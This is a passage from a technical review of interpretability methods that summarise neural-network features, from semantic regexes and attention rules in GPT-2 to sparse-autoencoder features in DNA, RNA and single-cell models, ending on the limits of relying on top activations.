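The trees were quick to build, taking about 48 hours on one graphics processor for all 18,432 neurons, or about nine seconds per neuron. Analysts can also search them. Foote and colleagues looked for trees with the same token in both the activating position and the context, and found a neuron that responds to repeated sequences of the form "ab … ab", whatever the tokens are. However, the neuron's tree cannot represent that general rule. It can only list the repeated tokens in the examples used to build it, so it will miss a repeated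 pair of new ones.

*From Token Lists to Graph Motifs* (2026) uses another kind of graph, without the paths. It describes autoencoder features in GPT-2 small with weighted graphs of tokens that occur together around a feature's activations. Such a graph shows which tokens occur together, which a matrix does not. But its shape depends on the window size, the number of tokens kept and how often two tokens must co-occur to be linked, much as a DNA logo depends on its threshold.

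### Semantic regexes

A tree of exact tokens can't generalise from "red" and "blue" to "green". Boggust, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Regexes*, address this with a small formal language modelled on regular expressions, the search patterns that programmers use to find text. They developed it by looking through thousands of features and adding a component whenever a pattern kept recurring. Its main components are these:

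| Component | Example | What it matches |
|---|---|---|
| Symbol | `[:symbol color:]` | The exact string "color" |
| Lexeme | `[:lexeme color:]` | Forms of the word, such as "colors" and "coloring" |
| Field | `[:field color:]` | Words for colours, such as "red" and "blue" |
| Context | `@{:context politics:}([:field color:])` | "blue" in "a blue state" but not in "blue skies" |
| Quantifier (?) | `[:symbol a:][:field color:]?[:field flower:]` | "a red rose" and also "a daisy" |

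Two components side by side mean that the second immediately follows the first, and a vertical bar between them means "or". A feature that activates on times such as "7 p.m." becomes `[:field time:][:symbol p.m.:]`. This is close to a two-column matrix, except that a category replaces the 50,000 scores in the first column.

Boggust and colleagues studied features from sparse autoencoders for GPT-2 small and Gemma-2-2B. They had GPT-4o-mini write a semantic regex for each feature from the ten texts that activated it most strongly. They compared these with ordinary English descriptions from two other methods, which also used GPT-4o-mini. Max-acts gives the model 20 texts with the activating tokens marked, and token-act-pair gives it five texts as lists of tokens with their activations.

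The semantic regexes were shorter, with a median length of 41 characters, compared with 55 for token-act-pair and 139 for max-acts. They were also more consistent. When GPT-4o-mini was given different text samples for the same feature, it produced identical semantic regexes 33.6% of the time, compared with 12.2% for token-act-pair and 0% for max-acts. Consistency helps an analyst notice that two features have the same function. For example, two features in different layers of Gemma that both activate on "Advertisement" have identical semantic regexes, though their English descriptions differ.

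Boggust and colleagues also claim that semantic regexes are as accurate as English, but their own results don't fully support this. They tested descriptions of three sets of features on six measures, including whether GPT-4o-mini could use a description to recognise activating texts. Max-acts had the higher average in 17 of the 18 comparisons. Some of the gaps are small, but for one set of Gemma features, semantic regexes scored 0.58 and max-acts 0.77 on a measure of how well descriptions rank activating texts above random ones. The researchers base their claim on a statistical test of whether semantic regexes fall short by less than 5%, which semantic regexes passed in five of the 18 comparisons.

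The format may be only part of the problem. Max-acts used twice as many texts, and GPT-4o-mini had to learn the new language from a short explanation and a few examples. Boggust and colleagues report that the model sometimes misread the components, both when writing descriptions and when judging them.

People had less trouble in a study with 24 AI experts. Each participant read three semantic regexes and three max-acts descriptions, all for different features. For each one, they wrote three phrases that should activate the feature and one near miss that shouldn't. The score was the feature's highest activation on the three phrases minus its activation on the near miss. Participants did at least as well with semantic regexes as with max-acts descriptions on 9 of the 12 features.

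This is weak evidence of an advantage, since only about six people saw each description. If the formats were equally good and there were no ties, semantic regexes would do better on at least nine of the 12 features about 7% of the time. All 12 features had accurate descriptions in both formats, so the study doesn't show how well people would understand a typical one. But the individual answers are informative. Every participant who saw the semantic regex for times with "p.m." included "p.m." in their phrases. One reader of the English description took it to mean any time in the evening and left "p.m." out.

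Short patterns can also mislead. The semantic regex for one feature was `[:field days of the week:]`, and many participants wrote a single word, such as "Monday", which barely activated the feature. It responded to days of the week within full sentences, and the longer English description prompted participants to write such sentences. Another semantic regex, `[:field musician:]`, describes a feature that activates on names such as "Taylor Swift", though a reader would expect it to activate on "guitarist" too.

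An ordinary program also can't run a semantic regex as it can run a tree, because a person or, usually, a language model has to judge whether "teal" belongs to the field of colours or whether a sentence is about politics. Even a symbol is ambiguous, since the language doesn't specify whether "fruit" also matches "Fruit". The language also has no wildcard for a gap of unknown length, so the pattern "If … then" has to be replaced with something vague, such as "then" in the context of a conditional sentence.

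### Rules read from attention weights

Friedman and colleagues instead read their rules from the network's weights. They studied attention layers, which move information between tokens in a language model. Each attention layer has several heads. At each position, a head compares a query vector from the current token with a key vector from each token up to and including the current one. It converts the results into attention weights that add up to 1, then uses them to average those tokens' value vectors.

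They trained a sparse autoencoder on the output of each head in GPT-2 small, and used an existing autoencoder for the vectors that enter the layer. The activation of an output feature at position t is then approximately

activation(t) = max(0, Σ a(t, i) v(i)), with a(t, i) = exp(s(t, i)) / Σ exp(s(t, j))

The sums run over all positions up to t. a(t, i) is the attention from position t to position i, and v(i) measures how much the token at position i would raise the output feature if the head attended only to it. s and v are sums over the input features active at those positions, so each input feature has a value score and each pair of input features has an attention score. Both scores come from multiplying weight matrices and feature vectors, which requires no text.

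A skip-gram rule combines a key feature k with a query feature q. If k has a positive value score and the pair has a positive attention score, the output feature should activate when q is active at the current token and k was active at any earlier token. For the feature in the earlier example, the rule is "… If … then". The value score of "If" is 0.139 and its attention score with "then" is 0.132. The rule applies at any distance between the two words, so one rule covers all three example texts.

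The input autoencoder has 24,576 features, which makes about 600 million possible pairs. Friedman and colleagues reduce them as follows:

1. Take the 100 key features with the highest value scores for the output feature.
2. For each of these, take the 100 query features with the highest attention scores, which gives 10,000 pairs.
3. Rank the pairs by the product of the two scores.

This ranking uses no activating texts, though training the autoencoders required text. Step 3 can be replaced with a gradient, calculated on a small set of examples, that measures how strongly each pair affects the output feature.

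Friedman and colleagues tested the rules by predicting that a feature was active if any rule on its list matched. They plot precision and recall against list length, from about ten rules to 1,000, but don't print the values. The gradient ranking reached higher recall with short lists but had lower precision. Features in later layers needed longer lists and were still harder to predict. They conclude that around 100 skip-gram rules describe most features well.

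These results aren't comparable with those of Foote and colleagues, because Friedman and colleagues used an easier test. Half the test cases were among the feature's strongest activations, and the other half were random positions where it was inactive. Suppose a list of rules matches 80% of the active cases and 2% of the inactive ones. With equal numbers of each, precision is 98%. If the feature were active at one position in 1,000, as it might be in ordinary text, precision would be about 4%. Friedman and colleagues acknowledge that their test favours recall over precision. They also assign a precision of 1 to any list that predicts no activations, which may explain part of the advantage of the weight-based ranking.

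### Words that take attention away

A head's attention weights add up to 1, so if the head attends more to one token, it must attend less to the others. This produces what Friedman and colleagues call absence rules. For example, one first-layer feature activates on "com" at the end of a web address, following the rule "… :// … com", but its activation drops if "twitter" appears in the text. The token "com" has a higher attention score with "twitter" (0.097) than with "://" (0.079), but the value score of "twitter" is −0.007, against 0.119 for "://".

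As an example with invented attention weights, suppose the exponentials in the formula are 8 for "://" and 2 for all the other tokens together. The head then gives 80% of its attention to "://", which contributes 0.8 × 0.119 = 0.095. Now add "twitter" with an exponential of 30. The share of "://" falls to 20% and "twitter" gets 75%, so the total is 0.2 × 0.119 − 0.75 × 0.007 = 0.019. Nearly all of the drop comes from the attention "://" loses, rather than from the negative value score of "twitter".

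Words that suppress a feature are missing from its top activating texts, like the negative n-grams in Jacovi and colleagues' text classifiers. Friedman and colleagues confirmed that these words suppress features by adding one to the start of texts that activated first-layer features. The average activation fell, and it fell further with each extra copy, up to four.

It is less clear how common absence rules are. The paper gives the share of features with one as over a fourth in the first layer, then as over a third, and elsewhere as a majority, without naming a layer. The count is also a rough estimate. It considers only the top pair for each feature and requires the suppressing word to have a negative value score, although a word with a score of zero would take attention away just as well. But it also includes suppressing words that hardly ever occur in the same text as the pattern. For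 the features examined, between 5% and 25% of the texts that matched the skip-gram rule also contained the suppressing word.

Friedman and colleagues also found a few counting rules. For example, one first-layer feature tends to activate more strongly if "games" appears several times. Friedman and colleagues didn't add absence or counting rules to the lists in their precision and recall test, so nobody knows how much these rules would improve the predictions.

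The rules apply most directly in the first layer, where each input vector corresponds to a token and an analyst can write a rule in words. In later layers, the keys and queries are features that need their own descriptions, and the layers in between may have transformed them in ways the rules don't capture. The rules also treat each pair separately. For example, the match between "If" and "then" might increase attention while a large distance between them reduces it. The activation would depend on the balance of these effects, which a single pair does not show.

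### What each format can express

The "If … then" feature is easy to write as an attention rule but awkward to write in the other two formats. For a list of colour names, the semantic regex is the shortest of the three.

| Pattern | Neuron to Graph | Semantic regex | Attention rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any colour name | One path for each word found or substituted | One field | One rule if the network has a colour feature, otherwise many |
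| "If", any gap, then "then" | One path for each distance | Only as a vague context | One skip-gram rule |
| "p.m." directly after a time | One path for each time found | One field and one symbol | Order but not adjacency |
| "com" unless "twitter" occurs | Not possible | No component for "unless" | An absence rule |
| Strength of the activation | Stored for each path | Not included | Calculated from the scores, but tested only as active or inactive |

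The formats also have different weaknesses. The tree makes exact predictions but covers only the tokens in its examples and their substitutes. A semantic regex generalises to new words, but only as far as its reader's idea of the category matches what activates the feature. Attention rules can reveal patterns that no example contains, but a list of 100 pairs is hard to understand, and it covers one attention head rather than the whole path from the text to the feature. Trees and semantic regexes are easier to apply to a sparse-autoencoder feature deep in a model because they need only its activations.

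Unlike those three, ordinary code can express the rule for repeated sequences in one line, because a program can compare tokens, count them and measure distances. In *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026) had the language model Claude Sonnet 4 write Python programs that predict where each attention head attends in a text. To measure the overlap between real and predicted attention, they compared the two weights for each token, then divided the sum of the smaller weights by the sum of the larger ones. If a head splits its attention 70% and 30% between two tokens and the program predicts 100% and 0%, the overlap is 0.7/1.3, or 54%.

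The best program for each head reached an average overlap of 69% in GPT-2, 74% in TinyLlama-1.1B and 79% in Llama-3B. But for 95.8% of GPT-2 heads, the best program was one written for a different head. Using only each head's own program would lower the average to about 54% in GPT-2 and 35% in TinyLlama. Many GPT-2 heads attend mainly to the first token of the text, whatever it is, so a short program can match them closely without explaining much.

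The programs can be run, so Hayes and colleagues were able to substitute them for the heads. Replacing a quarter of the heads increased perplexity, a measure of how badly the model predicts the next token, by as little as 16%. In TinyLlama, however, deleting those heads did about as little damage, so the test is little evidence that the programs are right for that model. The programs also describe where a head attends, not when a feature activates. To use them as feature summaries, the language model would have to write code that predicts activations, which Hayes and colleagues did not try.

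## What has been read off the features of DNA and RNA language models?

DNA and RNA language models learn from raw sequence much as text models do, by predicting a hidden letter or the next one. Their alphabet has only four letters, which mostly removes the vocabulary problem that makes a matrix impractical for text. The alignment problem remains, because a feature deep in such a model can depend on letters thousands of positions away. Researchers have built matrices for some of these features, but more often they have named a feature by comparing its activations with existing genome annotations. They have tested only a few of the names using altered sequences.

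### Choosing a window for a deep feature

A first-layer filter 19 letters wide depends on exactly 19 letters, so its windows have a natural width and alignment. Features in deeper layers depend on more letters. In Koo and Eddy's network with a pool size of 2, each second-layer filter reads five blocks of two positions, so its activation depends on 28 letters. Features in language models can depend on far more. *Genome modelling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* (2026) introduces a DNA model that can read a million letters at once. A feature's activation in this model may depend on any of the letters read so far, so the analyst has to choose which part to cut out and align.

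Evo 2 predicts the next letter, so an activation can depend on the letter at its own position and on earlier letters, but not on later ones. If a window is centred on the activation, the letters in its right half cannot have influenced the feature, but they can still form a pattern. For example, one Evo 2 feature activates on the last letter of an exon, a stretch of a gene that cells keep when they cut out the introns. Nearly all human introns begin with GT, so a logo of centred windows would show a tall G and a tall T just after the centre. A window that ends at the activating letter leaves out these later letters.

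Deep features can also stay active over several neighbouring letters. Suppose a feature activates on the C of TGAC and on each of the next three letters. If the analyst cuts a window around every active position, each TGAC appears in four of the aligned windows, shifted by one letter each time. The column three places before the centre then holds T, G, A and C equally often and carries no information. If the letters around the motif are random, the whole logo has about one bit of information instead of eight. Keeping only the window centred on the highest activation in each run restores the motif if the peak always falls on the same letter of the motif.

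Tokens longer than one letter also blur the summary in some models. Nucleotide Transformer reads DNA in six-letter tokens, and a motif can begin at any of the six positions within a token. If all six are equally common, stacking the windows by token reduces the information content of the motif TGAC from eight bits to about 0.4. The analyst then has to realign the letters, as TF-MoDISco does with its seqlets. DNABERT-2's tokens vary in length, so windows with the same number of tokens contain different numbers of letters.

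### Matrices for Evo 2's promoter features

Evo 2's developers trained a sparse autoencoder on layer 26 of the version with 7 billion parameters. It turns the 4,096 numbers that the model computes for each letter into 32,768 features, of which 64 are active on average. To look for transcription-factor motifs among them, the developers proceeded as follows:

1. Run the model on 1,000 human promoters, each 1,000 letters long.
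2. For each feature, cut out the 31 letters centred on every position where the activation exceeds 0.0001.
3. Drop features that are active in fewer than 50 promoters, and discard windows whose letters vary least (those below the 25th percentile of entropy).
4. Count the letters in each column of the remaining windows and calculate the column's information content.
5. Rank the features by the height, sharpness, width and spacing of the peaks in their logos, and choose the final examples by eye.
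6. Use Tomtom to compare the chosen matrices with HOCOMOCO, a database of human and mouse motifs.

This is close to the procedure for first-layer filters, but the threshold is far lower than Basset's threshold of half the maximum. Almost any activation counts, and a weak one counts as much as a strong one. A million positions with 64 active features each would give about 2,000 windows per feature if all features were equally active, so small samples are less of a concern than poor matches. The windows are centred, so 15 of the 31 columns contain letters that come after the activation. The steps include no rule for keeping only one window from a run of active positions, so a feature with long runs would probably get a flat logo and a low rank.

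The ranking favours features with sharp logos, and the developers then selected among those by hand. Several of the results closely resemble known binding sites, which is good evidence that some features have motif-like activating windows. The results do not show how common such features are, because the developers do not report how many features they compared with the database or how many matched. The entropy filter can also remove many of the windows that define a feature for simple repeats, such as runs of A, because most of those windows would have low entropy.

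The developers do not describe testing these motif features on altered promoters, although in silico mutagenesis of the supposed binding sites would be easy to run.

### How the other Evo 2 features got their names

The developers found most of the features they named through what they call contrastive feature search. They ran the model on sequences with and without an annotated element and looked for the features whose activations differed most. They took the name from the annotation and did not need to align any letters.

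| Feature | Name | Evidence for the name | Altered sequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| f/19746 | Prophage | Largest difference between prophages and the surrounding bacterial DNA in 100 genomes | Scrambled parts of one region |
| f/24278 | Frameshift or early stop | Among the strongest responses to both kinds of mutation in human genes | Used to find the feature |
| f/28741, f/22326 | Alpha helix, beta sheet | Highest average correlation with protein structure in *E. coli* genes | None described |
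| f/15680, f/28339 | Coding sequence, intron | High activation inside the annotated regions and low outside | None described |
| f/1050, f/25666 | Start and end of an exon | The same measure, applied to exon edges | None described |

For exons and introns, the measure was

score = Σ f(i) (4m(i) − 3)

where f(i) is the feature's activation at letter i, and m(i) is 1 if letter i belongs to the annotated element and 0 if it does not. Activation inside the element adds to the score, and activation outside it subtracts three times as much. The developers calculated this for 50 stretches of human chromosome 1, looked at the features that most often had high scores, and picked one for each element.

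They then changed two of the definitions before measuring precision and recall on 1,000 human genes. The search had defined the start of an exon as its first 50 letters and the end as its last 50. For the measurement, the developers defined the start as the first 25 letters, to suit the feature's activations, and the end as the last letter only. A feature that activates only on the last letter of every 100-letter exon has a recall of 2% under the old definition and 100% under the new one. The new definitions describe the features more accurately, but the scores are no longer an independent test of names chosen in advance.

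The developers also applied the exon and intron features to a gene from the woolly mammoth, whose genome was not in Evo 2's training data, and the activations followed the gene's structure. This is limited evidence that the features work on unfamiliar genomes, because the training data included the African elephant, a close relative. The mammoth exon positions also came from comparison with the elephant.

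#### A prophage feature that ignores the letters under it

A prophage is viral DNA that has inserted itself into a bacterium's genome. Feature f/19746 activates on annotated prophages, and in *E. coli* it also activates on a CRISPR array, a region where bacteria keep short fragments of viral DNA, called spacers, between copies of a repeated sequence. One explanation would be that the feature recognises the viral letters in the spacers. The developers tested this with three altered versions of the region:

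- They scrambled every spacer and left the repeats alone. The activations on the spacers did not change.
- They kept the spacers and replaced all the repeats with one scrambled sequence, the same each time. The feature was silent on the first two spacers but activated on later ones.
- They kept the spacers and replaced each repeat with a different scrambled sequence. The pattern of activations disappeared.

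So in this region, the feature depends on a sequence being repeated, whatever that sequence is. In the second version, it activated only after enough copies had appeared to make the repetition detectable. The developers conclude that Evo 2 associates spacers with viruses rather than having memorised viral sequences.

A matrix would fail completely here because the activating windows contain spacers, whose letters are irrelevant, and the relevant pattern is a match between distant stretches, which no column can record. A matrix would have a similar problem with the frameshift feature, f/24278. A frameshift is an insertion or deletion that changes how a cell divides the rest of a gene into groups of three letters. The feature activates in the 100 letters after the mutation, which are the same as in the healthy gene apart from the shift. Both names depend on altered sequences, so they are better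 supported than names based on annotation alone.

The name "prophage" describes f/19746 only roughly. In an independent test in *LAMBDA*, a benchmark for finding prophages, the feature's activations clearly marked prophages in some genomes but were noisy or fell mostly outside them in others. After a clustering step, predictions from the feature had an average Matthews correlation coefficient of 0.636, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. A classifier trained on Evo 2's internal vectors reached 0.680. The feature's score is good for a single feature found without labels, but lower than a reader would expect after seeing only a few clean examples.

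Researchers can also test a feature by forcing it on and checking whether the model generates the corresponding DNA. *Interpreting Evo 2*, a report by Goodfire, the company that helped analyse the model, describes such experiments as promising but at an early stage.

### HyenaDNA and predicted binding sites

HyenaDNA is a much smaller DNA model that also predicts the next letter. In *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable Structure in Small Gene Language Models*, Guan, He and Zhang (2025) trained an autoencoder with 8,192 features on the third layer of a version that reads 32,000 letters. They took the training sequences from the human reference genome and shuffled the model's internal vectors so that vectors from the same sequence rarely appeared in the same batch.

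To name the features, they took the transcription-factor binding sites that the JASPAR database lists for chromosome 14, filtered them by motif frequency and p-value, and marked every letter as inside or outside each factor's sites. They counted a feature as active wherever its activation passed 0.15, and calculated precision and recall letter by letter. F1 combines the two as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

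Guan and colleagues found features for single letters and for binding sites. Feature f/357, for example, peaks at the Cs in a stretch of 500 letters, so a matrix with one column would describe it. The binding-site features matched motifs of two zinc-finger proteins and one protein of the MADS-box class, which plays a part in muscle development. Guan and colleagues plot the scores without giving the values, but they describe the precision of the binding-site features as relatively high and the recall as variable. They attribute the variation to the complexity and redundancy of regulatory DNA.

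The scoring method may explain some of the variation. A model that reads from left to right often cannot recognise a site until it has read most of it. Suppose a feature finds every copy of a ten-letter site but activates only on the last letter. Its precision is 100%, its recall is 10% and its F1 is 0.18. A feature that activates on all ten letters of only one site in ten has the same scores. The first feature is a much better detector, and counting sites instead of letters would show the difference.

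Using one threshold for all features is also a problem because features differ in scale. A threshold of 0.15 keeps almost all the activations of a feature that reaches 10, but only the peaks of one that never exceeds 0.2. Two features could therefore differ in precision partly because 0.15 falls at different points in their ranges.

JASPAR's sites are also predictions, made by sliding a matrix along the genome, and the protein never binds many of them in a living cell. High precision therefore shows that a feature agrees with an existing matrix, which is weaker than Guan and colleagues' claim that the model captures binding specificity. The agreement can also be indirect. If a site occurs mostly inside a DNA element that has copied itself across the genome, a feature that responds to the element will appear to respond to the site.

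Like Tomtom's matches, these need a correction for the number of pairs searched, which would be 819,200 for 8,192 features and 100 motifs. Guan and colleagues don't describe checking the selected pairs on a second chromosome or report the same search on an untrained network, whose features can also look interpretable.

A matrix of each feature's activating windows would answer some of these questions by showing whether the feature responds to the whole motif or to a fragment that is rare elsewhere, and whether the letters around the site belong to a longer repeat. The annotation names the feature but doesn't show which letters it responds to.

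### SAE-RNA and labels written from short strings

In *SAE-RNA*, Kim and Nam (2026) summarized each feature's letters, but not by position. They studied RiNALMo, an RNA language model with 650 million parameters, and trained a separate autoencoder with 10,240 features for each of six layers. They used 10,000 RNA sequences for training, which they acknowledge is few.

RNA usually consists of one strand that folds back on itself. Paired stretches are called stems, and the unpaired turn at the end of a stem is a hairpin loop. Kim and Nam ran the model on 2,000 RNAs whose letters already had such structural labels. For each feature they gave the language model GPT-5 a form with these entries:

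- the number of RNAs with activations, and the families they belong to
- the share of each letter inside the activating stretches
- the most common strings of two and three letters
- the average position of the activations, from 0 at the start of the RNA to 1 at the end, with its standard deviation
- some example stretches, with their letters and structural labels
- a list of more than 30 known RNA motifs

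Their sample form for feature 6510 lists GG, CG and GC as the top two-letter strings and GGG, CGG and GGC as the top three-letter strings. The average position is 0.24, fairly near the start. GPT-5 then described the pattern and wrote a short label with a rationale.

#### What the strings leave out

Unlike a matrix, a list of short strings loses the order of the letters in patterns longer than the strings. For example, GACGAUGA and GAUGACGA contain the same letters, two-letter strings and three-letter strings, in the same numbers. They differ at the third and sixth letters, so a matrix made from copies of one would clearly distinguish it from the other. A list limited to the top few strings loses more, including any rare letter that a feature requires. The example stretches can restore some of this information, but only if GPT-5 detects it in a handful of cases.

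The average position cannot replace columns, because it measures where a feature activates along a whole RNA, not where a letter falls within a motif. A feature that activates at both ends of every RNA and a feature that activates only in the middle both have an average of 0.5. The standard deviation distinguishes them, but it does not describe the motif either.

The form also has no background frequencies. In RNA that is rich in G and C, GG and GC will be common strings inside almost any set of stretches. A PSSM would divide by the background and might leave nothing. This matters even more for structure, as some of the published labels show:

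| Layer and feature | Label | Share of activations in that structure |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 9, 2053 | Poly-G, stem | 55% |
| Layer 9, 2200 | Poly-A, hairpin loop | 54% |
| Layer 9, 820 | Poly-G, external loop | 89% |
| Layer 18, 219 | Poly-U, stem | 50% |
| Layer 18, 10217 | U-rich, hairpin loop | 100% |

In many folded RNAs, about half of the letters lie in stems. A feature that activated at random positions could therefore have 50% or 55% of its activations in stems, so the two features with "stem" in their labels may not respond to stems in particular. The 54% for hairpin loops is more informative, because hairpin loops contain a much smaller share of the letters.

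#### What the label adds

Kim and Nam told GPT-5 to treat a feature as notable only if it had both a clear sequence pattern and a clear structural preference, and always to report the two together. The label "Poly-G, stem" therefore reads as if the feature detects runs of G in stems, but reporting the two together is not evidence that the feature depends on both. If runs of G usually occur in stems, a feature that responds to them anywhere will have most of its activations in stems. Placing the same run of G in a loop and measuring the activation would distinguish the two explanations.

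The motif list includes binding sites for named proteins, and GPT-5 had instructions to use a motif's standard name when the activations matched. A label such as "HuR binding site" could therefore add a claim about a protein that appears nowhere in the activations. None of the 15 labels that Kim and Nam print makes such a claim. All of them describe composition, such as "Poly-C" or "A-rich", and two include a statement that no structure dominates. This suggests that the labeling was cautious, but the printed examples also contain no specific motif of the kind that a matrix shows well.

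Kim and Nam tested the features on artificial sequences with altered motifs and found the activations too unstable to support conclusions. In long RNAs, they could not reliably tell a real local motif from a stray spike in activation. They call the method exploratory and recommend masking motifs and altering sequences before treating a feature as a biological marker.

### Other studies of regulatory DNA

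A position weight matrix works best when the network itself limits how much of the sequence a feature can depend on. *Learning monosemantic features in multitask DNA regulatory sequence models* applies autoencoders to the early convolutional layers of Borzoi, a network that predicts gene activity and chemical marks from DNA. A feature in these layers can depend only on a limited stretch of letters, however long the input is. The study reports hundreds of statistically significant position weight matrices. Its features correspond to motifs of transcription factors and RNA-binding proteins, and to transposable elements, which are self-copying sequences that could mislead a comparison with binding sites. When a feature responds to a transposable element, the matrix and the known motif it matches may describe only part of that element.

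Ali reports thousands of features in the DNA language models Nucleotide Transformer and DNABERT-2 that map to transcription-factor motifs. Because an apparent concept inside a model may only reflect sequence composition, Ali also intervenes on the features to test for this. The same concern applies to Scover's GC-rich filters.

Annotation matches also depend on the layer. *Hidden State Genomics* describes autoencoders for all 24 layers of a 500-million-parameter Nucleotide Transformer model. Correlations between features and maps of regulatory elements were inconsistent across layers and were not enough to establish what a feature does. The researchers therefore changed feature values inside the model and measured the effect on a classifier that predicts whether DNA binds cisplatin, a cancer drug. Some features could eliminate the prediction on their own, while features associated with binding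 shifted it step by step as more of them were present. The study concludes that the model represents local sequence patterns better than complex long-range regulatory logic.

A surprising match can also reveal a problem in the data. *Decode-gLM* matched features of Nucleotide Transformer to over 100 kinds of annotation, including a cytomegalovirus enhancer, a stretch of viral DNA that raises gene activity. The training data were supposed to exclude viral genomes, but the researchers traced the signal to contamination in reference databases, so the feature's label was correct.

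Some tools discard positional information. *GENOME-FACTORY* (2026) includes an interpreter that represents a whole DNA sequence as one vector, breaks that vector into sparse features, and uses regression to relate them to properties such as sequence length or the presence of a motif. This can show that a feature varies with a motif across sequences, but it cannot locate the letters responsible, so there are no windows to align. The developers call the interpreter an initial step, not a validated tool for discovery.

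### Models that read a cell as a list of genes

This loss of position is greater in single-cell models, because their input has no letters. Geneformer's input is a list of a cell's genes, ordered by relative activity. Genes next to each other in the list need not be neighbours in the genome. There are no sequences to align, so a feature's summary is in effect a single column with thousands of possible entries.

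Kendiukhov (2026), in *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic*, made such summaries for Geneformer and a similar model, scGPT. He trained an autoencoder on each layer and described every feature by the 20 genes with the highest average activation. He catalogued 82,525 Geneformer features and 24,527 scGPT features. These totals mostly reflect how many features he gave each autoencoder. For Geneformer, he used 4,608 features for each of the 18 layers, and nearly all of them were active at least once.

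He then tested whether the 20 genes shared a known function, pathway, protein interaction or regulator more often than expected by chance. At a false discovery rate of 5%, 52% of the Geneformer features and 31% of the scGPT features had at least one such match. One first-layer feature includes the genes RRM1, E2F1, MCM4, MCM6 and RAD51, and its matches are to DNA replication and repair. E2F1 is a transcription factor that raises the activity of MCM genes, but the list only groups the genes together and doesn't show which controls which.

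To test whether Geneformer uses its features, Kendiukhov set 50 of them to zero, one at a time. For the median feature, the output changed 2.36 times as much for genes that fitted the feature's annotation as for other genes. Some of this difference is built into the test, because the annotation comes from the genes on which the feature is most active, and setting a feature to zero has the largest direct effect where it was active. In scGPT the median ratio was 0.98, which means no preference, but Kendiukhov had to use artificial gene activities for that test and considers the ratio an underestimate.

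The test of regulatory knowledge used cells in which experimenters had reduced the activity of one gene. Of 100 such reductions, 92 altered at least one Geneformer feature. For 48 of the genes, all transcription factors, he checked whether the responding features were those containing the factor's known targets. They were for three. He had trained the autoencoder on a single cell line, so he trained another on cells from several tissues as well, and the number rose to five. None of the original three was among the five, so the matches look more like chance than partial knowledge of regulation.

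Kendiukhov concludes that Geneformer represents which genes are active together but very little about which genes control others. The evidence supports this for the features he extracted, but the test could have missed some information about control. Only about 2.5 features responded to the average change, which left few chances for a match, and the database of known targets is incomplete.

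## What do the strongest activations leave out?

Most of the summaries described so far start from the inputs that activate a feature most strongly, often only 10 or 20 of them. These inputs cover only a tiny part of the feature's activity. They can also look coherent even when the feature has no single meaning, as researchers found when they changed the corpus, replaced neurons with random directions, and ran the same methods on untrained networks.

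### A small sample from one end of the range

If a feature is active on a million tokens, its 20 strongest activations are 0.002% of the total. A random sample of 20 would probably include any pattern behind a large share of the activations, but the 20 strongest may miss such a pattern because they all come from the top of the range.

Suppose a feature is active on 1,000,000 tokens. Pattern A produces an activation of 10 on 10,000 of them, and pattern B produces an activation of 2 on the other 990,000. The top 20 activations all show pattern A, but a perfect description of A would cover only 1% of the active tokens. Even the top 10,000 show only A. Basset's threshold of half the maximum activation would also exclude B.

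The next layer multiplies every activation by the same weights, including those below the cutoff. If the feature's effect is proportional to its activation, pattern A contributes 10,000 × 10 = 100,000 units and pattern B contributes 990,000 × 2 = 1,980,000. Pattern B then accounts for 95% of the effect, although it doesn't appear in the list.

Inputs that activate a feature weakly can follow a different pattern from those that activate it most strongly. A feature adds up many contributions, and few kinds of input make nearly all of them large, so the inputs with the highest activations tend to resemble one another. Many different combinations can produce a moderate activation. *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives two examples from a news classifier. One feature has its highest activations on texts about nuclear weapons, but its activations between 1.58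 and 2.02 seem to concern international conflict more broadly. Another has its highest activations on texts about the Space Shuttle, but only some of its lower activations relate to spacecraft. The paper describes this pattern as common.

### How much of the effect comes from the top inputs

Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, measured this share in ResNet-50, a network that classifies photographs. Its neurons are convolutional filters, and they ranked the images by each filter's average activation over the image. They then set one filter at a time to zero and recorded the change in the network's accuracy and in its loss, the error that training minimises. The impact of a filter on image x is

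I(x) = (ΔAcc(x) − ΔLoss(x)) / 2

where both changes are fractions of the network's total over all images. The share of the effect that comes from the top images is the sum of |I(x)| over those images, divided by the sum over all 50,000.

| Images with the highest activations | Share of effect, all layers | First layer | Last group of layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 15 (0.03%) | 0.26% | 0.05% | 0.32% |
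| Top 100 (0.2%) | 1.5% | 0.3% | 2.0% |
| Top 1,000 (2%) | 10% | 2.7% | 14% |
| Top 5,000 (10%) | 31% | 12% | 39% |
| Top 25,000 (50%) | 77% | 55% | 85% |

MILAN, a well-known labelling method, uses 15 images to describe a neuron. The top 15 images matter about nine times as much as the average image, but there are so few of them that they account for only 0.25% of the effect. The weaker half of the activations accounts for 23%.

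These percentages do not apply directly to language models. A filter in ResNet-50 has some activation on most images, whereas a sparse-autoencoder feature is inactive on most tokens and has no effect there. The measure also counts the size of each change but not its sign, so small changes that would cancel out over many images still add to the total. This probably raises the share of the weaker activations somewhat, but is unlikely to explain a gap this large.

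A neuron's weaker activations can also come from a different subject than its strongest ones. One neuron in the last group of layers activates strongly on snow and skiing and more weakly on dogs and similar animals. Another responds to birds at every activation level, but the kind of bird varies with the level. Oikarinen and Weng therefore describe a neuron as a weighted sum of up to ten concepts, fitted to its activations on images from across the whole range. One description can include both snow and dogs, each with its own weight.

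### One neuron, three meanings

A top list also depends on the corpus. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) showed how much it does in BERT, a language model trained to fill in hidden words. Each input to BERT starts with a special marker, whose vector in the final layer commonly serves as a summary of the whole sentence. Bolukbasi and colleagues computed this vector for 624,712 sentences from four corpora. They call each of its 768 numbers a neuron.

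They first looked at the sentences that most strongly activated neuron 221:

| Corpus | Sentences | Top sentences for neuron 221 |
|---|---|---|
| Questions from Quora | 164,246 | Ask about the meaning of a song |
| Wikipedia passages from a question-answering data set | 58,645 | Begin with a date and report an event |
| Online novels | 198,085 | A character takes something out of a pocket, coat or briefcase |
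| Random Wikipedia text | 203,736 | No examples given |

This neuron's Wikipedia list includes a football club's plans for a stadium and a pilot ramming a German bomber, but someone who saw only the Quora list would call it a neuron for song meanings.

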